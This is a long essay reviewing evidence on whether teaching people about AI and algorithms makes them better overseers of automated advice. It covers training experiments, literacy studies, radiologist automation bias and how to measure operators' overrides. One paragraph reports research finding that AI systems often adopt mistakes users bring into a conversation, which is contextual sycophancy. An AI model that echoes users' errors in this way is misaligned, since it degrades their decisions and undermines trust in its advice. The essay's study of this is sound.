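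The complaint is fairer against broader versions of the view. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that AI literacy teaches people to operate within existing systems but not to question them. They want human oversight to include ethical judgement, awareness of one's own motives and the ability to pause before acting. These qualities are attractive, but the article is purely theoretical and the measures are still in development. Ehret (2024), in *Critical literacies in algorithmic cultures*, uses one young adult's experience to study how feeling and reflection combine when someone learns to "work" social media algorithms. A single case can suggest what to look for, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether a radiologist is ready to check scans.

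The answers to the four questions are hard to teach because they vary by workplace. What the caseworker knows about her manager's attitude to overrides will not help in another office. But the questions apply in other workplaces too, so a general course could teach people to ask them and leave each workplace to supply the answers.

Employers may not want to teach the awkward parts. A manager who discourages overrides is unlikely to say so in training, and the coal board's objection to Trist and Bamforth's paper shows that organisations sometimes prefer their staff not to hear about alternatives. A union or professional body could teach them instead, but it would need access to the workplace. Better course design won't remove this objection.

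### Error rates and suspicion

The socio-technical view could also give people an excuse to neglect statistics. Someone can talk fluently about power and institutions and still believe that if software catches 90% of false claims, 90% of the claims it flags must be false. Institutional knowledge would not correct that mistake, and could even hide it if they blame management for every bad result.

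The socio-technical view doesn't require this neglect. The mining researchers counted tons, absences and hours, and they adjusted for the conventional face's poor haulage even though this reduced their headline result. Institutional knowledge also helps people interpret error rates. The 27% depends on what the office records as a false claim. If the office stops counting honest mistakes as fraud, the share of correct flags will fall even though the software hasn't changed. The objection therefore holds against a course that replaces error rates with social analysis, but not against one that teaches both.

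A course about institutions can also make people suspicious of everything. Suppose a caseworker learns that her office chose its threshold to save money, and starts to doubt every flag. She will dismiss some wrong flags but also some correct ones, like the suspicious operator in the earlier example of 100 applications. An operator who distrusts every output is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones than an operator who trusts all of them.

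In principle, learning about the institution behind a system need not make operators distrust it in general, because useful institutional knowledge is specific. If the caseworker learns that investigators used to concentrate on one district, she has a reason to look harder at flags from that district and no new reason to doubt the others. Some institutional facts should make her trust the system more, such as learning that an independent team checks a random sample of unflagged claims each month. A course that teaches such facts may still make people more distrustful without making them more discriminating, and that risk remains until experiments have measured the effect of that particular course.

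### The moderate claim and the strong claim

Proponents of the socio-technical view can mean two different things. The moderate claim is that operators need institutional as well as technical knowledge. The strong claim is that technical knowledge has no meaning outside a practice, so a general course on algorithms teaches operators nothing they can use. A reader could reach the strong claim by applying Street's ideological model to algorithms and taking it to its limit.

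The socio-technical view has some merit, because each office decides what "false claim", "accurate" and "high risk" mean, and a caseworker who doesn't know those definitions can't interpret the number. But this supports only the moderate claim that she needs institutional facts in addition to the number. Once the office has settled its definitions, the calculation that gives 27% works the same way there as anywhere else.

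Computer scientists also have good reasons to study algorithms separately. Dourish, who writes about algorithms and digital culture, points out that a program may implement an algorithm but is not itself the algorithm. This distinction helps an operator when something goes wrong. If a program uses a sound method for ranking claims but reads dates in the wrong format, the remedy is to repair the program and keep the method.

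Scribner and Cole's results also count against the strong claim, although people often cite them to support the idea that literacy is a practice. Vai readers used skills from letter-writing to explain a board game out loud. The transfer was narrow, but there would have been none if the skill had no meaning outside letter-writing.

The moderate claim is much easier to defend. The mines and the Polish job centres both show that an organisation can get poor results from a system for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Researchers could test whether teaching operators about the organisation helps by giving two groups of caseworkers an hour of training. One group would spend the whole hour on error rates, and the other would spend 40 minutes on error rates and 20 on how to record an override and who reads the record. If the moderate claim is right, the second group should correct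 more of the wrong flags without dismissing more of the right ones. If it dismisses more flags of both kinds, the critics who warned about suspicion will have been right.

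## Does teaching people how a system works make them better operators?

Psychologists have tested versions of the technical view since at least the 1950s. They explain how a system works to one group, give another group different instruction or none, and set both the same task. The explanation has helped most when people could use it to work out what to do next, and much less when they had to decide whether to believe a system's advice.

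### A control panel, with and without a diagram

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights. Everyone learned ten procedures, two for when the panel was working normally and eight for when part of it had failed.

Half the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half were told that the device was a weapon on the starship Enterprise, and first studied a diagram of its supposed internal parts. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, which stored it, and a knob selected which accumulator fed the weapon. These participants had to pass a quiz on the diagram before receiving the same training as the first group.

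| | Studied the diagram | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Use of a shortcut after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts existed because the researchers had put unnecessary steps into some procedures. Someone who understood what the lights meant could skip them.

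The explanation saved the most training time when people first had to deal with a broken accumulator. Those who had learned by rote took two to three times as long to master these procedures. To them, turning the knob to another setting was an arbitrary step, whereas those who had seen the diagram could tell that the second accumulator might still work. But people spent an average of 19 minutes learning the explanation and saved only about 13 minutes of training, so its only net benefit was better performance later.

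Studying the diagram reduced errors overall, but it also led people to make about three times as many errors of one kind, deciding that the weapon couldn't fire and giving up without pressing the button. Both groups did badly when the weapon itself was broken. A light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be further along and switching to the second accumulator was pointless. Most people tried it anyway, including 80% of the diagram group, who had learned everything they needed to know that it wouldn't help.

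In a second experiment, ten people, five of whom had studied the diagram, had to discover the procedures for themselves. The diagram group averaged 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, close to the minimum of 7 for their method. Four of the other five began with a method that needed only 5 actions, but they averaged 26. On the first pass through the malfunctions, the diagram group averaged 9 actions per fault and the others 23. By the last pass both groups averaged about 8, although three people without the diagram ran out of time before their performance had settled. Practice had apparently made up for most of what the group without the diagram had not been told. An explanation may therefore add little for operators who see the same few faults every week, but it could help a lot if they often meet new ones.

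The diagram could have helped for several reasons, including the fun of the Star Trek story. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) separated these possible reasons in an experiment with 30 people. Ten learned the story and which controls connected to which parts, and ten learned only the connections. Five read about the general principles of the weapon, including some invented physics of matter and antimatter, and five received no explanation.

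People who knew the connections averaged 6.3 actions per procedure, with or without the story. Those who had read only the general principles averaged 17.7, and those with no explanation averaged 24.3. The last two groups were too small for the difference between them to be statistically reliable. Kieras concluded that the important knowledge was how the controls connected to the parts and to the flow of power.

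Both kinds of explanation exist for benefits software. A caseworker who learns that a blank "previous address" raises a claimant's score knows one of the connections and can act on it by asking for the address. An explanation of how a neural network adjusts its internal numbers during training is closer to the antimatter physics. It may be accurate and interesting, but it doesn't help her decide the claim in front of her.

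### Principles and procedures in a simulated factory

The control panel did nothing until someone used it, but many industrial processes keep changing, so their operators have to keep them running while also looking for faults. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, studied this kind of work with PLANT, a simulated production process. All four groups in the study received minimal instructions. One received nothing more, another also received procedures, a third also received principles about how the parts of the process affected one another, and the fourth received both procedures and principles.

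A written test showed that the groups had learned different things. This difference had no effect on whether they met the production goal or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar faults, but the groups with procedures controlled the process more steadily.

This result is a problem for the technical view, because principles ought to be most useful for unfamiliar faults. Procedures didn't help with those faults either. Morris's dissertation, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), used the same simulation and included a group that also learned how the principles and procedures related to each other. The principles still made no apparent difference. Morris recommended that trainers put effort into writing good procedures and be selective about theory. She also wanted organisations to assess operators on a real or simulated process as well as by asking them questions.

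Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed studies of process control going back to 1962 and found that teaching theory had not improved performance and had sometimes made it worse. In electronics, Williams and Whitmore found in 1959 that technicians knew the most theory immediately after training, when they were worst at finding faults. Three years later they had forgotten some of the theory but were better at the job. In two studies of mathematics, people who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about mathematics, while people who had learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems. An employer who tests operators only on theory could easily certify the wrong ones.

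An explanation helped with the control panel but not with PLANT. Rouse and Morris argue that theory is useful only when people also learn when and how to apply it. In several experiments on puzzles and problem solving, people failed to use a relevant clue or principle until someone told them it applied. People needed little such guidance with the control panel diagram, because it showed each control next to the part it affected. Operators have much more to work out when they are given a principle about how a whole factory behaves over time.

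Procedures also have a limit, since nobody can write one for an unforeseen situation. Rouse and Morris suggest training people on several systems, some unfamiliar, so that they have to rely on general principles. They report that this was more complicated than expected, but useful enough for training programmes in aviation and shipping to adopt it.

They also discuss whether people learn more by running a system or by watching it. Kessel and Wickens trained some people to detect failures while controlling a system by hand, and others while monitoring an automatic one. When everyone later monitored the automatic system, those with hands-on training detected failures better, possibly because they had learned which signals to watch. Another pair of researchers reached what looked like almost the opposite conclusion, so the effect may depend on how demanding the manual work is. The finding is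 still relevant to offices that automate a task and then ask new staff who have never done it to check the output.

### Short lessons about machine learning

A person who accepts bad advice from AI may never discover the mistake, unlike someone who presses the wrong button on a control panel and soon sees that the light hasn't flashed. A lesson for operators who use AI advice therefore has to lead to appropriate reliance, not just lower reliance.

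Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, gave lay people different tutorials before they made decisions with the help of a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance among people who were already fairly good at the task. The tutorials didn't change how much weaker participants relied on the model, which is understandable because someone who can't do the task has no better answer to use instead of bad advice.

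Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a randomised experiment with pupils in their last year of school. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the experiment, pupils who had read the text rejected more of the correct recommendations. Critics of institutional training worry that it will make people more suspicious but no more discerning, and this technical lesson had that effect.

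Warnings have similar problems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a lesson about the unreliability of AI as a source. The lesson lowered people's general trust in AI, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. People can apparently accept that chatbots make things up and still believe a specific false statement from one.

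Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked participants to classify images, including geometric shapes, with advice from an AI system that got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. A general instruction to be careful doesn't help people decide which advice to doubt.

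### A workshop with practice

The most encouraging result comes from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Its pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result, and changing the prompt or asking another question if necessary.

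Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

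Pupils who had attended the workshop did not reject significantly more of the good prompts, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. When pupils without training replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower than when they kept it, presumably because their own prompts left out something the chatbot needed.

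The workshop did not significantly improve pupils' ability to distinguish good prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that it mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem. If so, the workshop taught something close to procedural knowledge, even though it also explained the mechanism.

The study has several weaknesses. The school timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. The analysis also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Because the workshop combined explanation with practice, it's unclear how much each contributed. The study also didn't cover checking facts against other sources, which a caseworker must do to find out that a regulation cited in a draft letter doesn't exist.

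Lessons in prompting can also reduce a problem without solving it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that when a user brought a mistake into a conversation with AI, the AI often adopted it, which made both its advice and the user's final answer worse. A lesson on AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking directly, but errors still got into its advice. The researchers concluded that such lessons may not be enough without changes to the software.

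### Better test scores, same behaviour

In the PLANT experiments, teaching people principles affected what they knew but had no apparent effect on how they controlled the process. Recent courses on AI have likewise improved results on some measures but not others. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they averaged 55.2 on a general AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group, with the biggest difference in data literacy. The groups did not differ significantly on the two items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence.

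*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a robotics training programme whose first group had five trainees from the US Navy and eight from community colleges. Trainees did better on quizzes after each unit, but their scores on two broader AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. With so few people, the tests could have missed a modest improvement. Or the trainees may have learned the material of each unit but little that carried over to other questions about AI.

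Clerc and colleagues gave their pupils a questionnaire about generative AI, which asked, for instance, whether they knew the limits of ChatGPT. The answers were unrelated to how well the pupils did on the science problems. An employer who ends a course by asking staff how confident they feel will probably learn little about whether they can catch an error.

### Showing people how the model reached its answer

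Designers can also show people how a system works while they are making a decision, instead of teaching them beforehand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the result.

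When the model was simple and visible, participants were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow it more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which is the most important part of oversight. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them.

Those participants were lay people, whereas Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested 220 clinicians. The clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients using recommendations from a machine-learning system, and the researchers compared their choices with those of expert psychopharmacologists. Overall, the recommendations did not make the clinicians significantly more accurate. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easy-to-understand explanation, the clinicians did worse than they had with no recommendation.

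One experiment suggests that too much detail may distract people from an obvious mistake, and the other that a brief, plausible reason may make a mistake more convincing. Both are evidence against the assumption that operators who can see why a system gave an answer can judge that answer well. An explanation helps operators if it contains something they can check.

### Teaching people where a system fails

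If an operator mainly needs to know when a system is wrong, it might be better to teach that directly. For example, the EDPS suggests training radiologists in the strengths and limitations of their AI tools. Trainers can tell operators about failures, let them experience some, or describe the kinds of cases in which failures are common.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some participants experienced cases in which the aid was wrong, while others were only told that it could be. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the available information before accepting a diagnosis. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, since they still didn't check everything they needed to.

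He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had less success with a larger group. Their 234 participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They made an initial decision, saw an AI system's advice with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then made a final decision. Some participants also practised finding mistakes in the advice and highlighting on eight reviews, with feedback after each. This practice made them underestimate the system and rely on it less, without making their reliance more appropriate. The researchers had expected it to help people tell good advice from bad.

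The results may differ partly because participants in the industrial simulation could check a diagnosis against the readings, whereas a hotel review contains no such evidence. Someone who doubts the advice about a review can only guess, and people are not very good at recognising fake reviews. If this explanation is right, experience of failure makes people more careful, but that leads to better decisions only when they can also check the advice.

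The choice of practice cases could matter too. In the hotel experiment, the advice was wrong in half of the practice reviews. Trainers have good reason to include many failures, because someone practising with a system that is right 90% of the time would need about 50 cases to see five mistakes. But trainees may assume the practice cases are typical, so a trainer who includes many failures should say so and give the real error rate. Trainers also have a reason to show some ordinary successes, because He and colleagues thought that seeing the system's weaknesses early might have put people off.

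The remaining option is to teach operators patterns in a system's errors, such as "this model is unreliable on questions that involve dates". *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why an earlier attempt had not made people more accurate when working with a language model. One difficulty is finding the patterns. Researchers use software to group a model's failures, and the lesson will be poor if the groups are.

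The other difficulty is how researchers measure success. A person may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question about dates but be unable to answer it alone. Their final answer is still wrong, so the experiment records no benefit. The paper proposes measuring how well people can predict whether the model will succeed, and treats teaching of this kind as a promising way to reduce over-reliance. The proposed measure is a fair test of whether people know how the model behaves, and it would be enough for an operator who can pass a doubtful case to a specialist. But if the operator has to decide alone, the accuracy of the final answer better reflects what happens to the claimant or patient.

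### Which training for which job

Good experimental evidence supports teaching people who operate equipment directly how the controls connect to the parts, especially if they will face faults that the manual doesn't cover. There is better evidence for teaching procedures than principles when the task is to keep a changing process steady. Neither finding justifies a general course on the science behind a system.

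There is less evidence about people who judge AI advice, which is the job of most operators discussed so far. Practice seems to work better than explanation alone, particularly when trainees encounter real mistakes and can check them. But this conclusion depends heavily on one experiment with 24 people and one school study without random assignment, and the hotel experiment shows that practice can fail. General warnings and short texts about how AI works have the weakest record, since they tend to lower trust without improving judgement.

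Most participants in these AI experiments were pupils or lay people who had little at stake and took the test within minutes or days of the lesson. A caseworker who handles flags for a year gets far more practice but also has far more time to become complacent. She knows her field better than the volunteers knew hotel reviews, but the clinicians who followed bad advice on antidepressants did so despite knowing their field. Studies of longer training for professional crews, including work in simulators, are a separate body of evidence.

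The weak results for teaching mechanism don't show that the socio-technical view is right. These experiments compared explanations with procedures, practice, warnings or nothing, and none tested whether operators do better after learning who set a system's goals or what happens to people who object. The participants also had no manager, and anyone who noticed a mistake was free to reject the advice. The experiments therefore measure whether people can recognise an error, but not whether they would act on it at work.

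## Are people who know more about AI better at judging when to trust it?

The training experiments compared people who had just had a lesson with people who hadn't. Other studies measure what people already know about AI and test whether those who know more rely on it more sensibly. The links are mostly weak, and in some cases people who know more rely on AI less sensibly. These studies can't establish cause and effect, because people who know a lot about AI also tend to differ from others in education, work and interests. But they can help an employer decide whether to choose operators by how much they know about AI.

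### Self-rated knowledge and overestimation

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem before answering, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. On average, they got 12.98 right but estimated 16.50. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so the typical participant would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

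Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item scale with three parts. The researchers correlated each part with how far participants had overestimated their score. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

| Self-rated AI literacy | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.14 |
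| Practical application | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

People who said they understood the technology gave higher estimates of their own scores, but they didn't score higher. The correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation, far too little to predict how any particular caseworker would behave.

In the second study, the researchers offered 452 participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. The 245 who used ChatGPT still overestimated, guessing 17.13 on average when their average score was 13.31. This time the correlation with critical appraisal was significant too, so the two studies together don't establish that technical knowledge is worse for self-judgement than a critical attitude.

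The other 207 people in the second study worked without AI. They scored 9.71 but guessed they had scored 13.62, an overestimate of 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the ChatGPT users. ChatGPT raised scores but barely changed overconfidence, which suggests that it did not cause the overconfidence found in the first study.

Another problem with the literacy scale, which Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rated themselves. Someone who overestimates their knowledge of AI will probably overestimate their test score too. That alone could produce a correlation of 0.2, even if real technical knowledge had no effect.

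Overestimating a score also differs from trusting AI too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overrated their own competence relied on AI too little. A radiologist who overrates her own ability to read scans may dismiss a correct warning from the software. If she instead overrates how well she and the software perform together, she may accept a wrong one.

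The confidence ratings that participants gave after each problem are closer to what an operator needs. In the first study, they averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In a random pairing of a right and a wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An office that asked staff to send only their doubtful cases for a second check would therefore miss many mistakes. In the second study, ChatGPT users who rated their technical understanding highly were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The first study found no significant link between self-rated understanding and this ability.

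### AI knowledge and following advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had to decide within seconds whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

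Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's "AI background" by combining a two-question quiz with how much the person had heard about AI and their experience with using it or with programming. People with the lowest background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people trust AI too much when they know a little about it and become realistic as they learn more.

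That may be right, but switching is a poor measure of automation bias, because someone who switches after good advice has done the right thing. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often sensible. The top of the curve is also uncertain for knowledge, since only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The one result on accuracy is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%.

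Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and did measure errors. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

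The cadets' better results don't clearly support the technical view, because the kind of AI knowledge that the index measures apparently wasn't what protected them. They knew considerably more about AI than the public, and all of them receive some teaching about it, but AI background didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet. The cadets had also volunteered, had military training, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

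The cadets rejected correct recommendations about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. If training explains the cadets' results, it helped them reject bad advice but not accept good advice.

The cadets did respond to whether an adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training. They switched nearly twice as often for the tested ones (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between them. A habit of asking how well a system has been tested could be more useful to an operator than a good quiz score, although the descriptions in this experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

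### Who wants to use AI?

People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it, according to *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Six of the paper's seven studies measured knowledge with tests instead of self-ratings. In one, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students who answered ten more questions correctly rated their use about half a point lower on average.

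People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. They were also more likely to see it as magical. Tully and colleagues argue that a machine that seems funny or sympathetic feels magical to people who don't know how it works. Their last study supports this explanation. People who knew less were more willing to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as emotion or humour, but less willing to use it for other tasks. Calculating a fraud score is probably one of those other tasks, so the overall finding that people who know less are more willing to use AI may not apply to the benefits office.

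*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) narrows the finding further by reanalysing one of the seven studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The reanalysis separates writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other tools, which included image generators and health apps. The link between low literacy and use was strong for the other tools, but for writing assistants its statistical significance depended on which other characteristics were adjusted for. The link for the other tools was mainly with whether people had tried them at all. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the literacy test had about a third lower odds of having tried them.

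None of these studies measured whether people used AI well. A student who won't use a chatbot for an essay may be showing good judgement, or may be missing out on useful help. Operators often don't get to make this choice, since their employer has already decided that they will use the system.

### Does knowing the job help?

Knowing the work might help an operator more than knowing about AI. Two experiments tested this by giving less experienced and more experienced radiologists the same wrong suggestions.

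*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) is the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. The supposed AI system suggested the correct category of cancer risk for each of the first ten of 50 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. The system had marked something harmless on half the scans.

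| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong | Harmless spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI and with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| High | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Experience helped in both, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half the mammogram cases wrong after a wrong suggestion. With the brain scans, the false marks had no visible effect on the most experienced group, though that group contained only three people and the result could easily have been different with another three. The tasks also differed, because the aneurysm software pointed to a particular spot where an expert could recognise a normal loop in the vessel, while a suggested category for a whole mammogram gives the reader less to check.

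The mammography figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the study used a simulated system whose suggestions the researchers supplied. The figures also compare radiologists' accuracy after correct suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the drop may exist because correct suggestions raised accuracy.

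Even the novices in the aneurysm study benefited from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, though they also gave more false alarms with it. Withdrawing the software to protect novices from automation bias would leave more aneurysms undetected, so a hospital would do better to have an experienced colleague review what they report.

No study here compares AI knowledge with job knowledge in the same people, so we can't say how much each helps relative to the other. But the evidence that job experience helps people resist wrong advice is at least direct, while the evidence for general AI knowledge relies on self-ratings, a very hard quiz and measures of willingness.

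### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

A self-rating scale is cheap to administer, and trainers may be able to use it to find out who feels unprepared. But it is a bad way to select or certify operators, because confident people score well on it. In the French school experiment, pupils' answers about their knowledge of AI were unrelated to how well they worked with a chatbot.

Knowledge tests avoid this because they have right answers, but what they measure depends on who chooses the questions and how. For one of their tests, Tully and colleagues gave Long and Magerko's 17 competencies to Claude and ChatGPT-4 and asked for a multiple-choice question on each. The result is a reasonable test of general knowledge about AI, but it can't establish whether people have the competencies, because several of them are skills.

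Both questions in the nine-country quiz were also so hard that they could hardly distinguish a fairly well-informed person from an ignorant one. They were more useful among the cadets, 14% of whom got both right, but two questions are still very few for judging what anyone knows.

A better test for operators would cover the system they use. A trainer could ask the caseworker how many of the next 100 flagged claims she expects to be false, which kinds of claimant the software handles badly, and what she must do if she disagrees with it. The first two questions test knowledge of the software's behaviour, and the third tests procedural knowledge. For the benefits software described earlier, a good answer to the first question is about 27, not 90. She could pass this test and still accept a wrong flag when she is busy, so an employer also needs to examine what operators do in practice.

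### Two operators who agree with the system 95% of the time

The easiest measure of operators' behavior is how often they agree with the system, since the software usually records it, but this measure is seriously misleading. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Operator A overrides exactly those 50, Operator B overrides 50 correct decisions, and Operator C accepts everything. A and B both agree with the system 95% of the time, but A ends up with no errors and B with 100. C agrees 100% of the time and ends up with 50.

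| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right outputs reversed | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Final decisions that are right | 100% | 90% | 95% |

A and B have the same agreement rate, but A removed every error and B doubled their number. C looks the most careless but does better than B. An operator who overrode 50 decisions at random would do almost as badly as B. On average, only two or three of those 50 decisions would be errors, so about 905 final decisions would be right.

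Each correct override removes one error and each mistaken override adds one, so overriding reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. To judge an operator, a manager therefore needs to know both the share of wrong outputs the operator corrects and the share of right outputs the operator leaves alone. Missing a wrong output and overriding a right one may also need different weights. For example, a radiologist could reasonably accept several needless follow-up scans to find one more aneurysm.

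Spanish police, for example, use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software proposes a risk level, and the level affects how much protection the woman receives. In 2022 Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the proposed level in 95% of cases.

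The police may well defer to the software, but this figure, which critics often cite as evidence, can't establish that they do. Officers who changed 5% of the ratings could resemble Operator A, Operator B or anyone in between. The rules also inflated the rate of agreement, because officers could raise the proposed level but not lower it. An officer who thought the level was too high had to leave it unchanged and was counted as agreeing. Officers also answered the questionnaire themselves, so they could influence the level before it appeared, as the Polish counsellors did when they chose which boxes to tick.

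Checking whether the changes were right is harder than in the example of 1,000 decisions, because a woman whose rating an officer raises gets more protection. If that prevents an attack, the officer's good decision looks like a false alarm in the records. Attacks on women whose low rating nobody changed are more informative, though some may have been impossible to foresee. The police could ask experienced assessors to rate a random sample of cases without seeing the software's rating or the officer's. The assessors would sometimes be wrong too, but the police would learn much more from comparing the three ratings than from the 95% figure.

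### Planting mistakes on purpose

Airport security uses a more direct method, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, she sees a message that she caught a fictional threat or missed one. Because supervisors know which images contain a planted threat, they can calculate the share she finds during ordinary work.

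The radiology experiments used much the same idea, since the researchers knew in advance which suggestions were wrong. An employer could do the same during normal work. The benefits office might add fictional claims to the caseworker's queue, including a few that the software has flagged for a bad reason and a few that it has wrongly passed. A hospital could mix in old scans with a known diagnosis and a false AI mark. Both would have to make sure that no planted case led to real action, such as stopping a real person's payment.

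The planted cases need to include correct outputs too. If every planted output is wrong, an operator who overrides everything will get a perfect score, and staff who fear failing the test will learn to override more. The office also needs many cases before it judges anyone. A caseworker who catches 70% of wrong outputs on average could easily catch as few as 10 or as many as 18 out of 20 planted ones, so if staff were ranked on 20 cases each, the ranking would mostly reflect luck. Pooling the results for a whole office gives a reliable figure much sooner.

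Operators may also learn to recognise the planted cases, particularly if the fictional claimants all have tidy files. If wrong outputs are normally very rare, planting more of them makes operators look harder, because people do so when they expect to find something. This distorts a measurement of how well operators normally catch errors, but it may help when the planted cases are used as a safeguard.

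A caseworker may miss a planted mistake because she didn't recognise it, or because she had two minutes for the file and a manager who dislikes overrides. The office can find out which by giving staff similar planted cases away from the queue, with no time limit and no record of overrides. A caseworker who misses the mistakes there too probably needs training or more experience. If she finds them there but misses them in her normal work, she already has the knowledge, and the office should look at her workload and at how it treats people who object.

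## What happens when informed operators lack the time, authority or incentive to object?

A caseworker who catches mistakes in a quiet test but not in her normal queue may have too little time, lack the authority to change a result, or expect trouble if she tries. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### Four conditions for effective oversight
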